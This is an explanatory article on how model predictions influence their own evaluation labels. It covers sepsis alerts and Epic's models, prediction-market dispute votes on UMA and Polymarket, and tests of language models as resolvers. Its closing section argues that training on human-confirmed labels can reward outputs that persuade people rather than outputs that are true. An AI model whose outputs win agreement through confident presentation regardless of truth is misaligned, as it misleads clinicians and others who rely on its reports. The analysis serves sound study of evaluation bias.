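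Records rarely state when a doctor first suspected an infection, so the software infers the time from orders. Wong and colleagues required a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. They also required organ dysfunction to appear between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. A culture counts even if nothing grows in it. If a patient has an infection but never gets a culture and antibiotics, her label is "no sepsis", and an alert that correctly identified her counts as a false alarm.

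Other definitions of sepsis identify different patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three definitions on the same 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Of these, 5,832 met Sepsis-3, 3,881 met a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that requires sustained antibiotic treatment, and 2,366 met the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care.

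### How an uninformative alert can look accurate

Suppose 1,000 patients all have organ dysfunction, and a model flags 500 of them at random, so its alerts contain no information. Clinicians order cultures and antibiotics for 10% of the unflagged patients on their own suspicion. The alerts make them more cautious, so they order both for 40% of the flagged patients. Since every patient has organ dysfunction, these orders determine who is labeled positive.

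| Label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (cultures and antibiotics) | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| No sepsis (neither) | 300 | 450 | 750 |

The model flagged 200 of the 250 recorded cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and left 450 of the other 750 patients unflagged, a specificity of 60%. If the hospital had run the model without showing clinicians its alerts, they would have ordered cultures and antibiotics for 10% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients. The model would then have flagged 50 of 100 recorded cases and left 450 of the other 900 patients unflagged, so its sensitivity and specificity would both have been 50%, no better than chance.

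This can happen even if clinicians treat no one unnecessarily. Suppose 40% of the patients in each group really have an infection, and clinicians recognise all of these infections with an alert but only a quarter without one. All 200 flagged patients with a sepsis label then really have sepsis. The errors are among the unflagged patients, 150 of whom are labelled "no sepsis" because clinicians missed their infections. This resembles verification bias in diagnostic studies, except that the record shows a negative result instead of a missing one. Blinding would not remove this bias, because the alert has already changed the orders from which the program computes the label.

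### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Alerts can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would suffer organ failure without an alert, and a model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its sensitivity is 80%, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 40%. Clinicians treat all 200 flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 failures. The records then contain 60 failures, 40 of them in flagged patients, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 67% and its positive predictive value 20%. If treatment had prevented all 80, both figures would be zero.

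In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published model. They changed some patients' outcomes to represent successful treatment and left the predictions unchanged. Measured accuracy fell as clinicians acted on more alerts and as treatment became more effective. In further simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured positive predictive value about 65% below. A hospital that relied on such figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

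Their correction adds the prevented outcomes back. In the example, a hospital that knew treatment had prevented 40 failures could add them to the 40 it observed among flagged patients, and recover the true positive predictive value of 80 out of 200. The 40 prevented failures are hard to estimate because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make an effective treatment look useless. The hospital has to account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and it cannot test whether it has done so. The method also assumes that the model affects clinicians only through its alerts. It applies only to models that make a single yes/no prediction per patient or encounter, whereas sepsis models typically produce a new score every 15 or 20 minutes.

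A sepsis alert can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. The alert prompts cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence of suspected infection, but the antibiotics may also prevent the organ dysfunction that the definition of sepsis requires. If the patient's organs are already failing when the alert appears, treatment comes too late to prevent the label. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how early the alerts come and how well treatment works.

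### When the chart already shows what clinicians suspect

A model can perform well for the wrong reason even if clinicians never see its output. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its risk score may rise because she already suspects sepsis, and the patient may meet the definition of sepsis some hours later. The prediction has not influenced anything, but an alert at that point would add nothing to what she already suspected.

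Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this for the first sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis under a combination of the surveillance and Medicare definitions. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

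| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and found a similar gap. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that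 predicted the onset of Sepsis-3 perfectly could still prompt treatment later than clinicians would have chosen.

The drop to 0.47 may exaggerate how much the Epic model depended on clinicians' orders. Predictions made before treatment were also based on less data. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each hospitalization before the cutoff, which can give patients without sepsis more time to reach a high score. Those patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. This difference could help explain why the model did slightly worse than chance.

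Excluding predictions made after treatment began does not remove labels that result from alerts prompting treatment. In the example of 1,000 patients, every alert comes before the orders it prompts, so the uninformative model would still have 80% sensitivity under this stricter test. Michigan used Epic scores of 6 or more to generate alerts. If clinicians received these alerts during the study period, even the lowest row of the table could include some labels they prompted.

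### Epic's newer model, with live alerts and without

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four US health systems just after each had switched to it, and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the range fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. The newer version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' existing suspicions than the first did.

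However, clinicians were receiving the model's alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed when and how often clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and so inflated the model's measured accuracy. They find some reassurance in the rate of sepsis, which did not change significantly after the switch. They also argue that the new alerts changed clinicians' routines less than an entirely new system would have, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

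But the earlier alerts make the stable rate less reassuring. Suppose the hospital in the example had previously shown alerts from another uninformative model, which flagged its own random half of the patients. The records would have contained 250 sepsis cases before the switch and 250 after, yet the new model would still score 80% and 60%. The rate could also stay the same if alerts prompted some extra sepsis labels and prevented organ dysfunction in an equal number of other patients.

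Live alerts can also distort a comparison between versions. At all four health systems, the first version kept running silently after the switch, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, lower than the newer version's at each site. In the example, the old random model's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50% once the hospital hid its alerts, although the new model is no better. The newer version's AUROC could likewise be higher partly because clinicians saw its alerts and not the first version's.

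Silent tests, which hide a model's scores from clinicians, provide a useful check. Dutta and colleagues ran one on the newer version after training it on their own hospitals' data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's general version on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. All the figures below use versions of the Sepsis-3 definition.

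| Hospitals | Alerts | AUROC per hospital stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | Live | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Mass General Brigham | Silent | 0.89 | 0.84 (sepsis within 8 hours) |
| Tufts Medicine | Silent | 0.86 | 0.62 (sepsis within 8 hours) |

Measured per hospital stay, the silent results fall within the range of the live ones, so the newer version can perform this well without its own alerts influencing the labels. This doesn't rule out inflated results at a particular hospital with live alerts, because the patients, the training and the details of the definition all differed. A silent test also removes only the influence of the model being tested. If an older alert is still live, its effect on the labels may inflate the results of any new model that tends to flag the same patients.

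Alerts can't explain the low figure at Tufts, because clinicians never saw the scores. For the result per hospital stay, Tuttle and colleagues used a patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This ignores false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At Michigan, where such patients stayed for days, the same kind of scoring could have made the model look worse. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alarms for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

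Mass General Brigham's figure per prediction is much higher, perhaps because its version was trained on local data. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so a model can't score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after admission, when most cases appear.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test on their silent scores and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion fits their results for predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But when only predictions made before the first lactate order were counted, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A related measure of how often high scores are right rose, which suggests that the restriction had changed the mix of patients, so the fall doesn't cleanly measure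 dependence on orders either. The AUROC for the same silent scores also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 under the surveillance definition to 0.94 under Medicare's.

### A live alert in two emergency departments

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, where its alerts were live throughout 2023. Clinicians received an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters, and 550 of those patients developed sepsis within six hours. The positive predictive value was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%. These figures are uncertain because a separate analysis in the paper implies that 1,126 patients, not 550, had an alert in the six hours before sepsis.

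Over the whole hospital stay, the positive predictive value was 31.4%. This overstates how well the model predicts sepsis, because in half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that the active alert may have encouraged clinicians to order antibiotics and cultures. If that were the only distortion, the model's true accuracy would be even lower than they reported, which would strengthen their conclusion that it performed poorly. But prompt treatment may also have prevented some cases, which would have made the model look worse than it was.

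The researchers simulated a random alert for comparison, and it had a sensitivity of only 1.3%. But clinicians never saw the random alerts, so these could not prompt orders. To find out how much of the real alert's sensitivity came from prompting, the researchers would have had to show clinicians random alerts as well. Few hospitals would agree to that, though some might agree to withhold a random share of the real alerts.

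### When a model's advice stops a test

A label goes missing when a doctor cancels a test because of a model's prediction. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen measured the effect of these missing labels on accuracy. They simulated alerts that appeared whenever a model was confident of a blood test's result, and assumed that the test was then never done.

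The alerts remove cases that are easy to predict from the data used to evaluate the model. Suppose doctors order 1,000 tests. The model makes confident predictions for 600 of them and is right on 95% of those, and it is right on 70% of the other 400, so its true accuracy is 85%. If doctors cancel the 600 tests with confident predictions, the hospital sees results only for the other 400, and the model appears to be 70% accurate. In the simulated deployments, the AUROC measured from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low, an error large enough for a hospital to scrap a model that works.

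Missing labels can also make a model look better than it is. In a separate simulation with artificial data, a model with a true AUROC of 0.84 appeared to score 0.68 when mostly hard cases remained in the records and 0.91 when mostly easy ones did.

The proposed correction is to withhold some alerts at random and give the resulting labels more weight. If the hospital withholds 10% of the 600 alerts, doctors carry out those 60 tests, and the model is right on about 57. Each of the 60 represents ten flagged orders, so the hospital counts it ten times, which gives about 570 correct predictions out of 600. Adding the 280 correct predictions from the 400 unflagged orders brings the total to about 850 out of 1,000, which matches the model's true accuracy of 85%.

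This works because the hospital sets the chance of withholding an alert. Doctors probably ignore alerts for reasons that the records don't contain, such as how ill a patient looks. So if the hospital showed every alert and estimated how often doctors ignore them, weighting the ignored cases by that estimate would not make them represent the rest. Corbin and colleagues therefore treat the label as missing whenever an alert appeared, even if the doctor went ahead with the test. The hospital also has to make sure that doctors can't learn about a withheld alert another way.

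The resulting estimate is less precise. If the hospital withheld only 1% of the alerts, about six tests would represent all 600 confident cases, and one unexpected result would change the estimated accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Withholding sepsis alerts

If the hospital withholds advice to cancel a blood test, the patient just has the test her doctor already ordered, but withholding a sepsis alert could delay treatment she needs. Ansari and colleagues compare withholding alerts to a perpetual randomised trial, and object that it may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on them for care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect outcomes, also notes that it is difficult to keep a group of patients outside a model's influence, and describes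 methods for monitoring models with data they have already affected.

Statistical weighting can't replace randomisation if a hospital follows a fixed rule. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that the usual methods need some randomness in who receives an intervention. If every patient with a score of 6 or more triggers an alert, the hospital has no patients in that range without an alert to give extra weight to.

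A hospital could instead pause the intervention or run a randomised trial, in which the control group gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that simply combining the control group with the treated group may lead the hospital to choose the worse of two models. Treatment prevents outcomes, so a model that gives high scores to the patients who benefit most will appear to have raised false alarms. The researchers propose reweighting the treated patients to resemble what would have happened without treatment, using estimates of each patient's risk and of how much treatment helps. In their experiments, this picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

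For a sepsis alert, the trial would have to randomise the alert itself, because the orders that follow it are part of the label. A hospital could do this most easily when it first introduces a model, before clinicians rely on it and while nobody knows whether it helps. One trial might not be enough, since clinicians may come to trust the alerts more or less over time. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe a way to repeat their randomised test periodically to monitor such changes.

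The control group's labels would still depend on what clinicians suspected without an alert. If the model detected an infection that clinicians missed, and nobody ordered a culture, the hospital would record "no sepsis" and count the prediction as wrong.

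## People who resolve forecasting questions and disputed markets

A resolver declares how a forecasting question came out, and that ruling becomes the label for every forecast on the question. Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance, so the price is the crowd's prediction. Researchers score prices against the resolutions, and developers can score AI forecasters the same way.

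### Who decides

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, resolves its own markets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes an operations team that checks outcomes against sources named in advance, such as official statistics or league results. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Staff also resolve questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it.

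Polymarket, whose traders use cryptocurrency, lets holders of a digital token called UMA settle disputed markets on its main international platform by vote. Anyone can buy the token, and most voters are anonymous.

All of these platforms publicly display the price or the crowd's forecast. A resolver looking up a football score has no use for it, but one who has to interpret an unclear rule can see which answer the crowd expects.

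### How UMA settles a market

Once an event is over, a proposer submits an outcome to UMA, such as "Yes", along with a bond. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual bond at $750. A rule change in August 2025 introduced an approved list of 37 proposers, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

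Anyone who thinks the proposed outcome is wrong can challenge it by putting up an equal bond. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, explains that the first challenge leads to a new proposal and a vote follows only after a second. Many challenges are routine, and more than half of those in Liu and colleagues' data arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the time set in the rules.

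To vote, people must stake their tokens, which means locking them up in the system. Each token counts as one vote. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, the options are "No", "Yes", "Unknown" and "Too Early". Voters submit secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An outcome wins if it gets the votes of at least 65% of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another round.

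UMA penalizes voters who miss a vote or choose a losing outcome. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the penalty for either was 0.1% of the voter's stake per vote when the system launched in 2023. The system shares those tokens among the voters who chose the winning outcome.

### Why voters have to predict each other

UMA calls this a Schelling point mechanism, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to go there. UMA relies on voters to coordinate on the truth in the same way. If every voter expects the others to answer truthfully, the safest vote is the true answer.

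But the system has no separate record of the truth, so it can only penalise disagreement with the majority. Suppose 100 people have each staked 10,000 tokens, and 80 vote "Yes" while 20 vote "No". Each "No" voter loses 10 tokens and each "Yes" voter gains 2.5, whether or not the event happened. A voter who is 90% sure that "No" is right, but thinks the majority will probably vote "Yes", does better by voting "Yes".

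The penalty for missing or losing one vote is small, but there are many votes. Devor reports 354 on Polymarket markets in March 2026 alone. At the launch rate, someone who missed or lost all of them would forfeit about 30% of their stake.

UMA voters can use the market price to predict each other's votes, because all of them can see it. If "Yes" trades at 96 cents, each voter knows that the others have seen the price and may expect them to vote "Yes". This can happen even if none of them thinks the price is good evidence about the event. A UMA voter only has to believe that other voters will follow the price, whereas a radiologist who defers to a model has to find its output persuasive or convenient.

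UMA's *Voter Guide* tells voters not to base their votes on the market odds, but it calls the odds a helpful sanity check and suggests extra research for anyone planning to vote against strong odds. This is reasonable advice for an individual voter, because traders with money at risk may know something the voter doesn't. But it makes voters more likely to catch mistakes that go against the odds than mistakes that agree with them. Suppose 20 honest voters have misread the evidence, and ten of them agree with the odds while ten disagree. If only the ten who disagree look again, and five of them correct themselves, then ten of the 15 remaining mistakes agree with the odds.

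The price is also less independent than it looks, because trading continues during the vote and traders are then betting partly on how the vote will go. Devor describes a market on whether President Trump would talk to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On 29 March, the odds on "Yes" began to climb and reached 96.5% without any fresh news, apparently because someone with roughly 10% of the voting power had announced a "Yes" vote on Discord, the chat platform where voters debate. A voter who treated the 96.5% price as evidence about the phone call would mostly have been relying on how another voter planned to vote.

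The market still resolved "No", despite the price of 96.5%. Polymarket published a clarification saying that credible reporting did not agree that the two had spoken, and dozens of voters switched. The clarification was probably a better guide than the price to how others would vote, since voters have never gone against one, according to UMA's *What Are Prediction Market Clarifications*.

Some voters seem to vote against their own opinion. *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* (DL News, mid-2025) reports that several people said voters choose what they expect others to choose. The reporter also saw a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting for an outcome they believed was wrong. In 26 of the 30 most recent disputes, at least 95% of the votes went to the winning outcome. Voters copying each other would explain this, but so would a run of easy cases, such as proposals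 plainly made too early. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the rules encourage people to vote for what they believe.

### Voters with money on the outcome

UMA voters can judge markets in which they hold contracts. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of a year of Polymarket and blockchain data, which Mint republished. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half the votes. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* describes similar concentration among nine wallets.

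Devor's analysis, for the financial magazine Barron's, found conflicts more often. Of 50 randomly chosen markets that had gone to a vote, 36 (72%) included voters with active bets, and those voters always voted in line with their bets. The gap between that share and the other analysis's one in five is too large to be due to chance. The two analyses may have counted disputes or linked wallets to accounts differently.

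Someone who believes the answer is "Yes" will both bet and vote that way, so a vote that matches a bet isn't necessarily dishonest. A former member of a voting committee admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes he was helping to resolve. He argued that voters without bets spend five minutes at most on research. He may be right that bettors study the evidence harder, but they also have a reason to reach a particular conclusion.

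Polymarket and UMA's backers reply that the problem is small. Only about 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. A recount without those votes could only partly confirm this, because a large holder who announces a vote may also sway voters with no bet.

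In some markets, enough money is at stake to make an attack worthwhile. Liu and colleagues compared the value of outstanding contracts in 3,029 challenged markets with the value of voters' stakes at the time. In 24 markets, the possible gain from a false resolution exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Attackers who won would pay no penalty, since they would be the majority. UMA argues that its token would lose much of its value during the week they would need to withdraw their stake. Liu and colleagues object that this loss doesn't depend on how much the attackers could gain from a particular market.

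Someone planning to swing a vote would usually want to swing it toward the outcome the market considers unlikely. With $30,000, they could buy a million contracts at 3 cents each and make $970,000 if that outcome won. The same money would buy about 31,000 contracts at 97 cents, for a profit of less than $1,000. Such corruption would make the market look less accurate than it was, whereas voters who defer to the price make it look more accurate.

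### Minerals, a suit and a peace agreement

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million in trading. There was no qualifying agreement, but a bettor proposed resolving the market as "Yes", another trader challenged the proposal, and the voters upheld it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a single actor used 25% of the voting power. The bettor who made the proposal told DL News that the US Treasury Secretary had announced a deal on television, and that its later collapse did not undo the announcement. According to a pseudonymous investigator, this bettor's wallet had $200,000 on "Yes".

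Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure, because public evidence showed that the answer was wrong. The proposer's defence depends on what counts as a deal. His reading of the rules favoured the answer he had bet on, so it is hard to tell whether the reading or the bet mattered more.

The wording was a much bigger problem in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading volume at more than $200 million. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets called this a suit, but some traders objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. The market resolved "No". The outfit was on camera, so more evidence about the clothes could not have settled the dispute.

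A market on peace between the United States and Iran raised a similar problem, with $345 million at stake. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reports that the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. In mid-June 2026, the decision was up to token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. Because an interim agreement may not lead to permanent peace, they had to interpret both the agreement and the contract.

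### Strategy's bitcoin sale and the lawsuit

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a very large amount of bitcoin. Traders exchanged more than $60 million in a market on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed this in a regulatory filing on 1 June, the day after the deadline.

Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone had proposed "No" before traders noticed the filing. Traders challenged that proposal and then a second "No". Polymarket stated in a note that nothing had confirmed the sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not count. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the price of "Yes" fell below 1 cent after the dispute escalated. The market resolved "No", while markets with the same question and later deadlines resolved "Yes" without a dispute.

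A forecaster who had predicted a sale by 31 May was right about what the company did but wrong according to the label. This can change a forecaster's score a lot. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No"), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the question resolves "Yes" and 0.81 if it resolves "No".

Two traders who had bought "Yes", William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and two of its executives in a New York state court. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), a Turkish news report, covered the case on 8 July. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, the complaint accuses Polymarket of changing the question after the event, from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin to whether anyone had publicly confirmed it.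 The complaint also disputes Polymarket's position that UMA decides, arguing that the company wrote the rules, posted the clarification, kept trading open and accepted the final outcome. These are allegations, but voters' record of never opposing a clarification supports the claim that Polymarket has considerable control.

Polymarket sometimes openly overrules UMA. In a 2024 dispute over whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency, the company disagreed with the UMA token holders' vote and compensated the "Yes" side. Anyone building a dataset from such a market has to choose between the token holders' answer and Polymarket's.

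The company is also changing how it settles markets. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* reports that Polymarket now uses prices averaged over 30 or 60 seconds for short-term cryptocurrency markets, after researchers found signs that traders were moving the bitcoin price just before settlement. Those traders would have been influencing the label by changing the event itself. In October 2026, Polymarket began testing a new system that can take resolutions from UMA, from the data provider Chainlink or from other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using the system in new markets. Automatic data feeds could reduce the number of votes on prices and scores, but they can't settle questions that require judgment, such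 as whether a peace is permanent.

### Separating the causes of a bad resolution

These disputes involve ambiguous wording, voters' financial interests and possibly the influence of the forecast. Each of these has a different remedy, so it helps to ask what would change if voters could not see the price.

Hiding the price would not make ambiguous wording any clearer. Voters would still disagree about the suit, and the result could go for or against the market's favourite. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their analysis because penalising a wrong vote makes no sense when there is no single right answer. But the price is also most likely to influence the label when the wording is ambiguous. A voter who finds both readings defensible has no reason not to choose the one that others seem to favour, like the annotators who accept any defensible suggestion.

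Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes depend mainly on later events and conflicting reports, rather than on wording. They gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 others, and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the models may have failed because a rule can look clear until an unusual event exposes a gap in it. For example, "Sells any Bitcoin by May 31" seems precise, but it is unclear whether a sale disclosed on 1 June would count.

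Hiding the price wouldn't remove voters' financial interest, because they know what they have bet on. A platform could bar people from voting on markets they have bet on, but anonymous wallets would make that hard to enforce.

Hiding the forecast from voters would remove only its own influence on their votes, and no published study appears to have isolated that influence. The evidence for it is circumstantial. UMA points its voters to the odds, its penalty gives them a reason to match each other, and some reportedly vote against their own beliefs. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a market on whether the Trump administration would declassify files on UFOs in 2025. It resolved "Yes" after late buying at 99 cents or more, though the government had released no documents. The high price may have influenced the voters, but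 the buyers may equally have known how the vote was likely to go. In the market on Trump and Xi, however, voters rejected the outcome that had been trading at 96.5%.

An experiment could test whether seeing the price changes how people resolve disputes, without affecting a live market. Researchers could give people the rules and evidence from old disputes, along with a randomly chosen price, such as 10 or 90 cents, and pay them for matching the majority. If people who saw 90 cents chose "Yes" more often, the price would have caused the difference. A second version that paid people for agreeing with an expert panel would show how much of the effect came from the penalty for voting against the majority and how much from ordinary deference to the price.

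Even if prices strongly influenced voters, accuracy figures for Polymarket as a whole would barely change. Suppose 1,000 markets each have a price of 95 cents and 950 of them should resolve "Yes". The average Brier score is 0.0475. If two markets go to a vote, in line with the 0.2% rate, and voters follow the price and wrongly resolve both as "Yes" instead of "No", the average falls to 0.0457, an improvement of about 4%. The calculation leaves out proposals that nobody challenged because they matched the price. It also wouldn't apply to a test made up of contested political questions, where votes are far more common. In April 2026, votes decided 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, according to Bloomberg.

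### Language models as resolvers

Token votes and staff reviews are slow, so several groups have tested whether language models can resolve questions instead. A developer can choose what the model sees, for example by leaving the market price out of its instructions.

Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi. For each question, the models received the same set of up to ten articles from a search engine, all published no later than a day after the resolution date. The label was Kalshi's own ruling. DeepSeek, the best single model, was right on 82.4% of questions, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right on 83.4%. Answering "No" every time would have been right on 59%.

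The models' accuracy was above 92% on sports and financial questions and below 67% on those about cryptocurrency and companies. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies an accuracy of about 71% on the rest. Kota proposes letting models resolve the easy questions and sending the others to people. People would then handle almost exactly the cases where seeing a forecast could influence them. Newer models would probably resolve more of these questions correctly.

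Kota cites a test in which Chainlink's model scored 99.7% on sports but 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency, and puts UMA's own model resolver at about 90%.

Kota also had the three models debate. Each saw the others' answers and reasons and could then change its own answer. Accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. So replacing people with models doesn't remove the judgment route if the models can see other answers.

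Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder material, 259 Polymarket markets that someone had disputed. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final resolution in 89.6% of cases. This may not mean that it can replace a token vote, because many of these markets may never have reached one. Polymarket requires two challenges for a vote, and the sequence that Wen and colleagues describe as typical has only one, so an unchallenged second proposal may have settled many of the markets. The models could also have found articles that quoted the market price or reported what voters were saying. And because the test scored agreement with the final resolution, a model that matched the voters on the minerals deal would have been counted as right.

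If a model resolves the questions used to score another model, both models may misread the same rules. The errors of Kota's three models were correlated, with coefficients from 0.53 to 0.69. Suppose a forecasting model and a resolving model each misread 15% of yes/no questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread about 2% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.6, both would misread about 10%. The forecaster would get credit for its mistakes on those questions, even if the resolver had never seen its forecasts.

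## Whether training on confirmed labels rewards persuasion

Developers also train models on confirmed labels, so deference can change the model itself as well as its score. The worry is that training gradually makes a model's outputs better at winning agreement, whether or not they are true. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The score used in training depends on the confirmed label.
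2. The output affects whether people confirm it, apart from whether it is true.
3. Training can detect that effect and reinforce it.
4. So training favours outputs that people confirm over outputs that are true.

An output is persuasive in this sense if something other than its truth, such as a confident tone, makes people more likely to confirm it, whether or not the model intends this.

Premise 1 holds for any developer who trains on confirmed labels, though often for only part of the data. If biopsies supply the labels for a third of the scans, training doesn't reward convincing mistakes on that third.

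The experiments on clinicians and annotators support premise 2, since people accepted many wrong suggestions that they would have rejected unaided. But training on confirmed labels rewards persuasion only if some outputs produce more deference than others. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a scan "benign" unaided and 40% would call it "cancer". If half of those who disagreed with the model deferred to it, whichever answer it gave, radiologists would confirm "benign" 80% of the time and "cancer" 70% of the time. Training on confirmation would then favour "benign", as would training on unassisted labels. If the deference rate for "cancer" were 80% instead, radiologists would confirm it 88% of the time, and training on confirmation would favour "cancer".

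Deference seems to vary with how a model's predictions are presented. Crowd workers tagging conversations about Covid-19 unanimously applied more of GPT-4's tags when the form highlighted them in advance than when it only listed them. The tags came from the same model each time, so presentation alone probably made a difference.

### Fixed labels and rewards for confirmation

Premise 3 is the crux, and whether it holds depends on how the developer trains the model. Ordinary supervised training fits the model to stored labels. Suppose version 1 of a model output "cancer" for a healthy scan, the radiologist accepted it, and the hospital stored "cancer" as the label. Training version 2 on that label makes it more likely to output "cancer" for that scan and similar ones.

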